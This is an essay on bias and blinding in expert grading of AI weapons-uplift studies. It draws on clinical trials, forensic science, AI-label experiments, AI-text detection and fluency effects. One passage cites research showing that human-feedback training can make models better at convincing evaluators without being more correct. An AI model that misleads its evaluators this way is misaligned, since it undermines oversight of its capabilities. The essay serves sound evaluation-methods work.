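Comparisons between different trials are confounded by other differences between them. Researchers who blind their assessors also tend to run better trials in other ways. That should make unblinded trials look more biased than they are, so it can't easily explain a null result. But Moustgaard and colleagues suggest how another difference could hide a real bias. Trials run in ordinary medical practice, where patients often skip their treatment, are less likely to use blinding and also tend to find smaller effects. If unblinded assessors add a fifth to the apparent benefit and poor adherence removes about as much, blinded and unblinded trials will show about the same effect.

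Blinding can also fail during a trial, for instance when a patient mentions a side effect that reveals their treatment. Such a trial still counts as blinded, which shrinks the measured difference between blinded and unblinded trials. The choice of meta-analyses may shrink it further. MetaBLIND could use only topics on which some researchers had blinded their assessors and others hadn't, which leaves out fields where everyone considers blinding essential. Reviewers may also be more willing to pool the two kinds of trial when their results already look similar.

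Trials with two sets of assessors are rare and have a selection problem, since researchers may be more likely to hire a second, blinded assessor when they already distrust the first. In their review of rating scales, Hróbjartsson and colleagues could check for one form of selection, whether researchers had published only striking examples of bias. The four trials that mainly studied observer bias showed less of it (0.07 standard deviations) than the other twelve (0.27), so selective publication probably didn't create the result.

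The average bias can also be zero when individual trials are biased, if some assessors favour the new treatment and others favour the old one, as in the eye-infection trials. Moustgaard and colleagues could not estimate this variation with any precision. They found their result surprising and still recommended blinding until someone repeats the study.

For weapons grading, the comparisons within trials deserve more weight because they show how knowing the arm changes the scores given to the same work, which is what an organiser would want to know about a set of plans. MetaBLIND is a good reason to expect an effect nearer the bottom of the range than the top.

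### Irrelevant case information in forensic science

A clinical assessor who knows the treatment may have learned something real about the patient. Forensic researchers have tested information that should make no difference. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports the best-known experiment, in which five experienced fingerprint examiners each received a pair of prints that they had judged to be a match about five years earlier in a real case. The examiners did not recognise the prints. A colleague told them that this was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Only one examiner still called it a match. Three said that the prints came from different people, and one could not decide.

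Only five examiners took part, and no comparison group judged old prints again without the story. Some reversals would have happened anyway, because forensic experts work with few standard criteria and the same examiner can reach different conclusions at different times, as *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* notes. A later test of palm prints gives a rough rate. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* reports that 226 examiners made 12,279 decisions and wrongly excluded a true match 9.5% of the time. At that rate, the probability that three or more of five examiners would do so is under 1%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation unless the old prints were much harder than the palm prints.

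Hall and Player (2008) used a larger sample and did not find an effect. They gave 70 fingerprint experts the same mark, telling some that it came from a murder and others that it came from a forgery. Many said that the case details had affected them, but the two groups reached similar conclusions. Dror and his colleagues objected that the participants knew it was a test. The experiments also differed in that a murder raises the stakes without indicating whether two prints match, whereas examiners in the Madrid experiment were told what the answer was. Graders who know the arm in an uplift study are more like the Madrid examiners, because everyone involved knows which arm is supposed to score higher.

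In another of Dror's experiments, experts read a written case and gave a verdict, a task closer to plan grading. For *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions* (2021), Dror, Melinek and colleagues sent 133 forensic pathologists an invented report of a child's death. The medical findings were identical, but one version described a Black child in the care of the mother's boyfriend and the other a White child in the care of a grandmother. Pathologists who read the first version were more likely to rule the death a homicide.

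Many pathologists protested in letters to the journal. Their best objections were that the experiment changed two things at once, so it cannot show that race had any effect, and that a caretaker's identity is legitimate evidence when some caretakers are more likely than others to harm a child. A weapons grader could similarly defend considering which arm a plan came from, by arguing that chatbots invent references and that plans written with their help need closer checking. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of how researchers edit scientific abstracts, notes that people often report reading AI-generated text more critically because they expect such errors. But a grader who checks references only in the model arm will find more errors there even if both arms contain the same number. Graders who check references should therefore check them in every plan.

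Most of this research is about how easily context can sway an expert, and none of it shows that forensic work is generally unreliable. *Beyond minutiae* cites the risk of contextual bias alongside several studies in which fingerprint experts were remarkably accurate. Weapons graders have no similar record of accuracy, because nobody can test the plans they grade.

Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which an examiner receives information:

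1. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene alone and records its features, its quality and how confident he or she is.
2. The examiner then receives the suspect's print and compares the two. Changes to the first record are possible, but only within limits, and the original entry stays on file with a note of each change.
3. Other information about the case comes last, and only if the examiner needs it.

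The blinding protocol above follows the same principle in its last step, where graders rate the model's help only after locking their other scores. In Anthropic's second trial, this step would have kept graders' opinions of AI from affecting their credibility ratings, but not their uplift ratings. Sequential unmasking protects only judgments made before graders receive the information, and it doesn't help if a grader has already guessed the source from the style.

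### Identical texts with AI and human labels

Experiments with false labels test whether people mark a text differently because they think AI wrote it. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) used short passages from the French writer Raymond Queneau's retellings of one trivial story in dozens of styles, along with versions by GPT-4. In the experiment, 556 people and 13 AI models judged the passages with no labels, with true labels and with the labels swapped. Both the people and the models favoured passages labelled as human-written. They sometimes praised a feature under one label and criticised it under the other.

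The models were more biased than the people. When 14 models judged one another's writing in a second experiment, the human label raised the rate of favourable judgments by an average of 25.8 percentage points. A company that replaces its weapons graders with an autograder should therefore blind the autograder too, for example by removing model names from the file it reads. Grading against a checklist of scientific steps would probably leave less room for such a bias than judging literary style, which has no rubric.

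Research on other material has mostly found effects in the same direction. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were labeled as AI-made. In another experiment, readers preferred news articles labeled as human-written, even though the computer-written ones had scored higher for credibility when nobody knew the source. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that readers rated AI-made advertisements above human-made ones when they did not know the origin, and that disclosing it reduced the AI advantage.

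Some results are null or partly null. In a study by Rae that *LLM or Human?* summarises, the label did not change how much readers trusted the quality of a text, but they considered writers who had used AI less qualified and thought they had made less effort. Even that could affect weapons grading. When applying Amazon's rule on terse bullet points, a grader who thinks less of people who use AI might give them the benefit of the doubt less often, even while judging every complete sentence fairly.

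The judges in these experiments were mostly students or members of the public, and many of the materials they judged were matters of taste. Experiments with specialists judging technical content are much rarer. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports one in which 265 physicians saw chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the physicians were told it came from an AI system. Radiologists, the specialists in this task, rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but physicians with less experience of X-rays did not. The label had no clear effect on either group's diagnoses, and both groups often followed wrong advice.

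Weapons graders are more like the radiologists than like people rating paintings, so their ratings might fall when they know that a participant used AI. But the physicians gave their opinions before late 2022, when few of them could have used a capable chatbot. Specialists who now work with AI every day may view it differently, so the penalty may have changed in size, disappeared or become a bonus.

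The mix of texts may also matter. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which readers penalise text they believe is AI-written when they think some texts come from AI and others from people. The penalty doesn't appear when every text has the same source. A grader in an uplift study reads a mixed set. In a trial like Reflection's, where all 20 participants had a model, general suspicion of AI would be less likely to affect the comparison, but knowing which model each person used still could.

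### From clinical scales to weapons plans

Hróbjartsson's rating-scale trials are the closest match to an uplift study. In both, an expert turns a complex impression into a number, adjacent points on the scale are hard to tell apart, and everyone knows the hypothesis. If weapons scores had a standard deviation of 2 points on an 11-point scale (an invented but plausible figure), the average bias of 0.23 standard deviations would change the difference between arms by 0.46 points. The bias of 0.09 standard deviations found where both assessors used the same procedure would change it by 0.18 points. Both changes are smaller than Amazon's one-point threshold, but either could explain much of the 0.25-point accuracy gain among OpenAI's students.

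Other features of clinical trials are missing from most weapons grading. A patient who knows about the treatment can describe symptoms more cheerfully, and a surgeon may be scoring his or her own operation. A written plan stays the same whoever reads it, and most graders had no part in writing it. These differences suggest that the bias is smaller in weapons grading than in clinical trials, except when experts develop a scenario with a model and then rate the model's help, which makes them much more like the surgeon.

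The direction of the bias is harder to predict than its size. Assessors in medicine usually favoured the new treatment, which suggests that graders would add points to the model arm, while the label experiments suggest that they would take points away. Both could happen in the same panel, depending on what each grader believes about AI. The average bias might then be close to zero even though individual scores were quite inaccurate, and a study with only two or three graders per plan could be biased either way, depending on which graders read which plans.

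A large study could include a direct test. Organisers could take plans that graders had already scored blind and send them to new graders, labelled at random as the work of a participant who had or had not used a model. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations requires about 300 readings under each label, and the same chance of detecting 0.09 requires about 1,900. Amazon's study involved at least 2,800 readings in all. The test would need fewer readings if different graders read the same plan under each label, because differences in the plans' quality would then cancel out.

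Having each grader give a score, see the label and then score again would need still fewer people. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) used this design to study how readers' impressions of an author change. But a grader who has just learned that AI was involved can easily guess the purpose of the experiment, and may keep the first score to look impartial. Random labels avoid that problem but temporarily deceive the graders, so organisers would have to tell them the truth afterwards and keep the mislabelled scores out of any decision about releasing the model.

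## Studies of whether blinded graders can recognise AI-written work

Removing the label from a plan does little to blind graders if they can tell from the writing that a chatbot helped. Most people can't tell. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were written by AI and were right 50 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. A few readers do far better, though, and a panel of graders may include some of them.

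### Frequent chatbot users

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote a counterpart to each with the same title and subtitle and about the same length. The freelancers labelled each article as human or AI and explained every decision in a paragraph. Nobody trained them or told them which answers were wrong.

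In the first batch of 60 articles, four people who never or rarely used chatbots for writing labelled 56.7% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones. Five people who often wrote with chatbots correctly labelled 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled only 3.3% of the human ones. Across all five batches, the majority vote of these five people was wrong on one of the 300 articles. The inexperienced readers were almost as confident as the experienced ones.

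The experienced readers relied most on vocabulary, which they mentioned in 53% of their explanations. They had learned which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed predictable sentence patterns, lists of exactly three things, faultless grammar and quotations that all sounded alike. Inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. Those cues would be a poor guide to technical plans, where a neutral tone is normal.

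Paraphrasing did not remove these cues. When a model reworded its articles before the readers saw them, the majority vote was still right about all 60 articles. Readers mentioned typical AI vocabulary more often (88% of explanations, up from 70%), presumably because the rewording added more. Russell and colleagues then collected the readers' clues into a guidebook and told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid everything in it. Four of the five readers still identified between 87% and 100% of its articles, but the fifth identified none because they took slang and contractions as signs of a human author.

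These were news and magazine articles written by models from 2024, and some of the cues, such as invented quotations, would rarely appear in a laboratory plan.

### Scientists and other specialists

Subject expertise seems to help people recognise AI-written text less than familiarity with chatbots does. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 detection studies from 2025 and early 2026. Twenty oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly identified the authorship of full-length manuscripts 54% of the time. Six coaches and athletes reached 67% on half-marathon training plans, which are the closest of these texts to a step-by-step plan. *LLM or Human?* cites a survey in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction did no better than chance on abstracts.

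Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text in the review were clearly above chance. This count is less conclusive than it sounds, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one read. Two people who rate applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result does not count as clearly above chance because there were only two of them. Weapons studies often have just two graders per plan, so this result is relevant to their organisers despite the small number of readers.

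One of the two clear successes came from a small study of online conversations. Participants who knew their partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. Weapons graders can usually guess that a study is about AI, so they are more like the first group.

In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight urologists, seven of them still in training, could recognise abstracts written by newer models. The urologists read 60 abstracts, four for each of 15 published studies: the original and one each by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. They said that generic wording and a lack of clinical detail made them suspect AI. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and they agreed with one another no more than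 expected by chance.

The urologists recognised 56.8% of GPT-5.5's abstracts as AI-written, but only 40.0% of Claude's. GPT-5.5's abstracts contained about twice as many figures as the others, which may have made them look mechanical. In a trial that compares two models, blinding might therefore fail for one model but not the other.

The last column below shows the difference between the shares of AI and human texts that readers suspected were AI-written, multiplied by a 0.4-point bonus, as in the earlier invented example.

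| Readers | AI texts suspected | Human texts suspected | Gap | Distortion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, frequent chatbot users | 92.7% | 3.3% | 89.4 | 0.36 |
| Russell and colleagues, other readers | 56.7% | about 52% | about 5 | 0.02 |
| Ramos, 63 university lecturers reading academic texts | 57% | 36% | 21 | 0.08 |
| Hack and colleagues, GPT-5.5 abstracts | 56.8% | 37.6% | 19.2 | 0.08 |
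| Hack and colleagues, Claude abstracts | 40.0% | 37.6% | 2.4 | 0.01 |

Most specialists would barely shift the result. But if a fifth of a panel could detect AI text as well as the frequent chatbot users, and the rest detected it only as well as the other freelancers, the panel's average gap would be about 22 points, nearly all of it from that fifth. Many specialists now write with chatbots every day, so organisers should ask graders about their chatbot use and check whether the heaviest users score the arms differently.

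### Plans that people write with a model's help

Most of these tests compared texts written entirely by a person with texts written entirely by a model. In an uplift study, a person writes each plan, but one participant may paste in whole paragraphs from the model while another only asks it a few factual questions. The signs of AI use are therefore weaker on average and vary widely between plans.

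Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the plans in the model arm contain pasted passages, and that graders suspect 90% of those plans and 10% of all others, including the internet-only plans. They would suspect 34% of the model arm and 10% of the internet arm, a gap of 24 percentage points. If they gave each suspected plan a 0.4-point bonus, the difference between the arms' average scores would shift by about 0.1 points. The effect would be larger among participants who paste more. If those are the participants who know least, a bonus or penalty would mainly affect novices, whose improvement the study is meant to measure.

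The required format also affects how easily graders can recognise AI-written work. Gupta and colleagues required answers in the first person and future tense, so anyone who pasted a chatbot's answer had to reword it. This format also removes a common but unreliable cue, since some readers assume that personal pronouns indicate a human author. Internet-only participants may copy polished paragraphs from web pages, some of which a model may have written.

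Other cues are in the content, and rewording does not remove them. In the freelancers' experiment, more than 60% of the articles by GPT-4o and by Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah, and only one of the five experienced readers noticed this. If many participants ask the same model the same question, their plans may share an unusual choice of method or order of steps. A grader who reads 40 plans has a good chance of noticing the repetition.

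*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) is one of the few studies of mixed authorship. Twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, and half of them were warned that software would scan their work for AI text. Then 251 judges compared pieces in pairs and chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, although the two sets did not differ in vocabulary, sentence structure or any other measured feature. Tabach concludes that the judges picked up on something the measurements missed. But the statistical test treated nearly 2,000 comparisons as independent when they involved only 21 writers, so one or two people with a naturally human-sounding style could have produced the difference. The experiment also does not show whether judges can tell assisted writing from unassisted writing, because every writer had the chatbot. An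 uplift study needs that comparison, made with technical plans and specialist readers.

### Asking graders to guess

An organiser can test the blinding directly by asking graders which arm each plan came from. A common summary of their answers is Bang's blinding index, which the biostatistician Heejung Bang introduced in 2004. For each arm:

**index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"**

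An index of 1 means that every guess was right, −1 means that every guess was wrong, and 0 is what random guessing would give. If graders read 50 model-assisted plans, guess 35 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and are unsure about 5, the index is (35 − 10) ÷ 50 = 0.5. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) mentions limits of 0.2 and 0.3 for successful blinding but calls them ad hoc.

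The index for one arm can mislead. The table below adds two possible sets of guesses about 50 internet-only plans.

| Invented case | Guessed "model" | Guessed "internet only" | Unsure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model arm | 35 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Internet arm, if graders can tell | 10 | 35 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Internet arm, if graders suspect everyone | 35 | 10 | 5 | −0.5 |

If graders suspect both arms equally, their guesses don't distinguish the arms, and the blinding has worked despite the index of 0.5 in the model arm. The average of the two arms' indices is the gap in suspicion between them, counting an unsure answer as half a suspicion. This gap is 0.5 if graders can tell the arms apart and 0 if they suspect both equally, so a 0.4-point bonus would distort the result by 0.2 points in the first case and not at all in the second.

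This pattern occurred in an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed. All 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, giving that arm a Bang's index of 1, but 19 of the 21 who received a sham treatment also thought it was real. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* criticises Bang's index for making such trials look unblinded, and instead compares how often people in each arm guess "active treatment". This comparison is more useful for an uplift study, although the separate Bang's indices for each arm show whether graders lean towards one answer.

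Small trials give imprecise estimates. With 50 plans, the 95% interval around an index of 0.5 runs from about 0.28 to 0.72. With ten plans per arm, as in Reflection AI's trial, guessing alone could produce an index anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6.

Medical researchers have used the index to test whether experts can tell AI output from human work. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists reviewed 3,495 initial readings of heart scans and guessed the source of each. They were right about 32%, wrong about 24% and unsure about the rest. The index was below 0.1 in both arms. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists did worse, with indices of 0.007 and −0.031. But these experts were judging diagnostic readings, which contain far fewer clues to their source than several pages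 of prose.

Letting graders answer "don't know" seems reasonable. In a 1990s statin trial, researchers pressed unsure patients to choose anyway. Of the 246 who did, 124 were right, almost exactly half, according to the counts in Muñoz Laguna and colleagues.

### When a correct guess is not a leak

A grader may guess "AI" simply because the plan is good. Suppose that a model improves plans, so that 60% of the model arm and 40% of the internet arm look better than the grader expects from an amateur. A grader who attributes every such plan to AI would get an index of 0.2 in both arms without noticing any feature of the writing. The correct guesses would then result from uplift and would not be evidence of bias.

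Medical researchers have also doubted whether asking patients and doctors to guess who received which treatment is a valid test of blinding. The 2001 CONSORT guidelines asked researchers to report how they had assessed the success of blinding. *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010) removed the request, citing a lack of evidence for the practice and theoretical doubts about its validity. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* explains that patients and doctors often know how the patient has fared by the end of a trial, so a correct guess may mean only that they expected the treatment to work. The 2025 guidelines still do not require the test, but encourage researchers who do it to report the full findings and their limitations. The problem is worse for graders of AI weapons evaluations, because their job is to judge the outcome.

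Asking graders for their reasons helps separate the two explanations. Someone who doesn't know which arm each plan came from can sort the reasons into remarks about style, typical chatbot errors and quality. If most graders wrote that a plan was too good for a novice, the index is little evidence of whether the blinding worked. Stated reasons are only a rough guide, though, since people don't always know why they suspect something. The urologists gave plausible reasons for guesses that were barely better than chance.

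When graders are asked to guess also matters. The cardiologists guessed after finishing each case, when their opinion of the initial reading could influence the guess. The radiologists guessed before making their own diagnosis, which avoided that problem but made them think about AI just before the diagnosis. An uplift study can avoid both problems by using separate readers whose marks do not count. They could guess after the first page and again after the whole plan. If they can identify the study arm from the first page, before they have seen enough to judge the science, they are more likely to be recognising style than scientific quality.

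Frequent chatbot users with no knowledge of weapons would suit this job, because they can spot AI prose but can't easily tell a good plan from a bad one. But security rules may prevent organisers from showing them the plans. Detection software is an alternative if it runs on the organisers' own computers. In the freelancers' experiment, the commercial detector Pangram was about as accurate as the majority vote of the five experienced readers, though it could be much less accurate on partly AI-written plans.

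### Removing the cues

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, describe the most thorough attempt to hide the source of technical writing from expert judges. They compared research proposals by 49 specialists in language technology with proposals by an AI system. Every proposal followed the same template, with fields for the problem, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all of them in one style. In a small test, expert judges trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time.

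Rewriting works as a blinding method only if organisers apply it to every arm. In the freelancers' experiment, where paraphrasing failed, the model reworded only the AI articles. Si and colleagues rewrote the human proposals too, so both sets ended up with the same machine-made style.

Each remedy can remove something that deserves credit, or add something that doesn't:

- **A common template** is cheap and leaves the participant's words alone. But part of a model's help may be to remind people of steps they would have forgotten. A form with a heading for each step gives everyone that reminder, so the study may underestimate uplift.
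- **Rewriting into one style** hides the most and would also reduce any tendency to give polished text higher marks. But a model may change the content just as a human editor might, and weak plans offer it the most to correct. The first author of the ideas study checked every rewritten human proposal for lost content. Doing the same for 700 weapons plans would take a specialist weeks, and many models would refuse to rewrite them.
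- **Removing citations** hides the invented references that give chatbots away, but also the real sources that show a participant knew where to look. A separate checker could verify the references in every plan and award those marks by a fixed rule, while graders see only a neutral marker where each reference stood.
- **Removing formatting** costs little when it affects only fonts and bullet points. Tables and numbered steps are different, because the order of operations may be part of what the grader has to judge.

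A pilot can show whether the stronger measures are worthwhile. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that testing for unblinding before a trial can reduce the risk during it. Organisers could have a few readers guess the source of some practice plans, multiply the gap in suspicion by the largest bonus they consider plausible, and compare the result with the smallest uplift that would affect their decision. With a gap of 24 percentage points and a bonus of one point, the distortion would be 0.24 points. This is about a quarter of Amazon's one-point threshold, so a shared template would probably be enough there. Organisers trying to detect gains as small as those of OpenAI's students would have much stronger reason to rewrite every plan.

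## Experiments on fluency, length and confident tone

Rewriting every plan in one style also helps because graders may reward good presentation even when blinding hides who wrote the text. If model-assisted plans are smoother, longer or more confident on average, this raises their scores more than the other arm's and looks like uplift.

### Varying the style while keeping the content

Researchers had documented this problem in chatbots before 2025. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people noticed fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a model on human approval can make it better at convincing evaluators without making it right more often. Most chatbots are given some training of this kind, so participants who copy from one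 may be using text that training has made persuasive.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a newer experiment that attached signs of high or low confidence to chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation, which would be a third of a point on weapons scores if their standard deviation is 2 points, as assumed earlier. Whether an answer was correct affected people's trust far more than the confidence shown beside it.

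Readers can also find a source convincing while knowing it is often wrong. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants took advice from a person or a language model and learned the adviser's real identity afterwards. When advisers were helpful only some of the time, participants thought both kinds were wrong equally often (an average of 4.0 on a 7-point scale). They still rated the model more persuasive, at 5.3 against 4.4 for the human advisers.

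Automated reviewers also give polished papers higher scores. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a model reworded human-written research papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the results. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score given by model reviewers from 5.69 to 5.94, though they may have scored it higher because a model wrote it rather than because it read better.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a way to separate the effects of length and completeness on model judges. The judges compared 50 answers with longer versions, padded with elaboration but no new facts, and compared complete answers with truncated ones. A judge that responds only to length should prefer the longer text in both tests, while one that responds only to content should prefer it only in the second. Three models favoured the padded versions, but they chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude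 slightly favoured the shorter text in the padding test and chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm a chatbot's answers were and how closely it tailored them to the user. It found that neither length nor readability predicted how much the chatbot persuaded people. But tailoring added only 21 words to an answer, so this result is a poor guide to what happens when one plan is twice as long as another.

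Readers may also not prefer the writing that most helps them judge. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tested several rhetorical patterns that an AI could use to help people evaluate claims. The most popular pattern produced no reliable gain in accuracy, and the pattern that helped most was only moderately popular. People became more confident after seeing any of the patterns.

### Whether expertise reduces the effect

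*Generics in science communication* (2026) compared ratings of scientific claims worded as general truths (a treatment "works") or as past results (it "worked"). Psychologists and biomedical researchers found the general wording less credible than laypeople did, and switching to the past tense raised their credibility ratings more than it raised laypeople's. Ratings by scientists from other fields did not differ from laypeople's. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the general claims as more credible than laypeople did, so a company should not assume that its autograder will rate such claims as low as a specialist would.

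A weapons plan covers several fields, so a grader who specializes in one may know little more than a layperson about another. Amazon's separate technical and operational panels reduced this problem but did not remove it, because each panel also estimated whether the whole plan would succeed.

Experts can still prefer longer AI-written text. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior diabetes clinicians answered questions about patients' glucose readings, then rated one another's answers and a chatbot's without labels showing who wrote them. The chatbot averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.58. The chatbot's answers were longer, but adjusting for word count did not explain the gap.

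The content of the answers wasn't held fixed, so the chatbot may simply have given better ones. The widest gap, 1.06 points, was for empathy, which isn't scored in any weapons rubric, so the overall difference is probably larger than a technical grader would have seen. The clinicians raised major safety concerns in 0.7% of ratings for both sets of answers.

Organisers can't rely on experts' own confidence to identify doubtful scores. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) analysed 384 expert ratings. Confidence averaged 3.58 out of 5 for correct ratings and 3.46 for incorrect ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. Familiarity with the subject predicted correctness no better.

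On this evidence, expertise reduces the influence of overconfident wording, at least in the expert's own field. It is less clear that expertise reduces the influence of length or apparent thoroughness.

### More complete, or only more written down

In OpenAI's 2024 trial, participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers and scored higher for completeness. OpenAI could not tell whether their answers were more complete or they had only written more down.

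The completeness rubric gave marks for including the practical know-how needed for the main steps. A participant who found a detail online but left it out therefore scored the same as one who never found it. But a real attacker who knew the detail could use it without writing it down.

Checking the marks again could not settle the question, which depended on what each participant had learned but left out of their answers. A second expert confirmed the first expert's scores and an autograder then checked them, but all three worked from the same answers.

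Lack of time probably doesn't explain the shorter answers. Participants had five hours, the median finishing time was about three, and only two of the 100 failed to finish. Those without the model presumably saw no need to write more.

OpenAI also recorded participants' web searches and conversations with the model, which would allow a partial check. If internet-only participants had often opened pages containing the details missing from their answers, much of the completeness gain would come from different note-taking habits. If they had never come across those details, the model probably supplied new information.

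The participant also affects how much of a model's wordiness reaches the grader. Doctors in *Editing with AI* (2025) who edited a model's draft replies to patients typically shortened them, from an average of 356 characters to 264. A biologist in an uplift study might trim a chatbot's answer in the same way, but a novice who can't tell which details matter has more reason to leave everything in. Length could then inflate novices' scores most.

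Amazon's instruction not to penalise terse bullet points solves part of the problem. It protects participants who write in note form and should reduce any difference between the arms that comes only from style. Gupta and colleagues still told graders to lower the score if a plan left out a crucial step or detail.

The rule can also hide real uplift. It applies when the grader is fairly sure that the participant could have added the detail with more time. If a novice with the model could have done so but an internet-only novice could not, a generous grader would credit the internet-only novice with knowledge they lacked and so understate the gap between the arms. The guidelines also define completeness partly by how "substantial" a description is, which may lead graders to reward length again.

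*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that when model judges marked medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher, even among answers to the same question. This correlation alone doesn't show whether the judges rewarded length itself, because a fuller answer usually takes more words. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises research suggesting that judges prefer longer answers mainly because they contain more information.

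Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found that longer model-written answers to the same exam question tended to score higher, with correlations from 0.60 to 0.74. But a comparison between the models that wrote the answers showed no reward for length itself. Lin's judges were also models and had a full rubric for most questions, so graders with only a general scale might behave differently.

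### Expert ratings checked against outcomes

The most direct way to find out whether experts overrate a written plan is to carry it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested research ideas this way, using ideas from their earlier comparison of language-technology specialists and an AI system. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers; 24 of the ideas came from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

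| Average score, 1–10 | AI ideas, before and after | Change | Human ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, experts expected the AI's ideas to be 1.17 points more effective than the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored 0.66 points lower on effectiveness. With only 43 ideas, that 0.66-point difference could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. A lead of 1.17 points would have exceeded Amazon's one-point threshold for a material gain.

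Most of the second-round reviewers had not taken part in the first round, so they may have been harsher. The human ideas' overall score fell by 0.63 points, which suggests that harsher marking, or general disappointment with real results, could account for about a third of the AI ideas' 1.98-point fall. These explanations could hardly account for the AI ideas' falls on the other three measures, on which the human ideas' scores barely changed.

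Smooth prose is unlikely to be the main cause either, because a model had rewritten all the proposals in one style before the first round. The first reviewers seem to have given credit for ambition, such as the large studies with native speakers or other experts that some AI ideas included. Those studies cost too much to carry out, so the researchers replaced them with automatic scoring in six AI ideas and no human ones. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions, so other weaknesses must have mattered too. Reviewers often assumed in the first round that a method would work, and rarely mentioned missing comparisons or high costs until they saw the finished project.

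A weapons plan could earn undeserved marks in the same way if it included careful checks at every stage that its writer couldn't carry out. The AI system in this experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer models may propose more realistic work. But Si and colleagues also found that scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, which is a reason for caution about expert predictions in general.

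Nobody can test weapons plans like this, but researchers can observe whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks involving skills that someone could misuse. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of the time. Staff who did not know which group each participant was in tested the samples against fixed criteria, mostly with instruments, so good writing could not affect the result.

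Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had forecast success rates of 27.0% with models and 12.0% without, or about 21 and nine people.

The forecasters clearly expected too many successes in the model arm. It is less certain that they were wrong about the relative advantage of having a model. They predicted a success rate 2.25 times as high, which falls within the 95% interval for the observed ratio (0.24 to 2.62). Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers underestimated how many internet-only novices would learn one basic skill.

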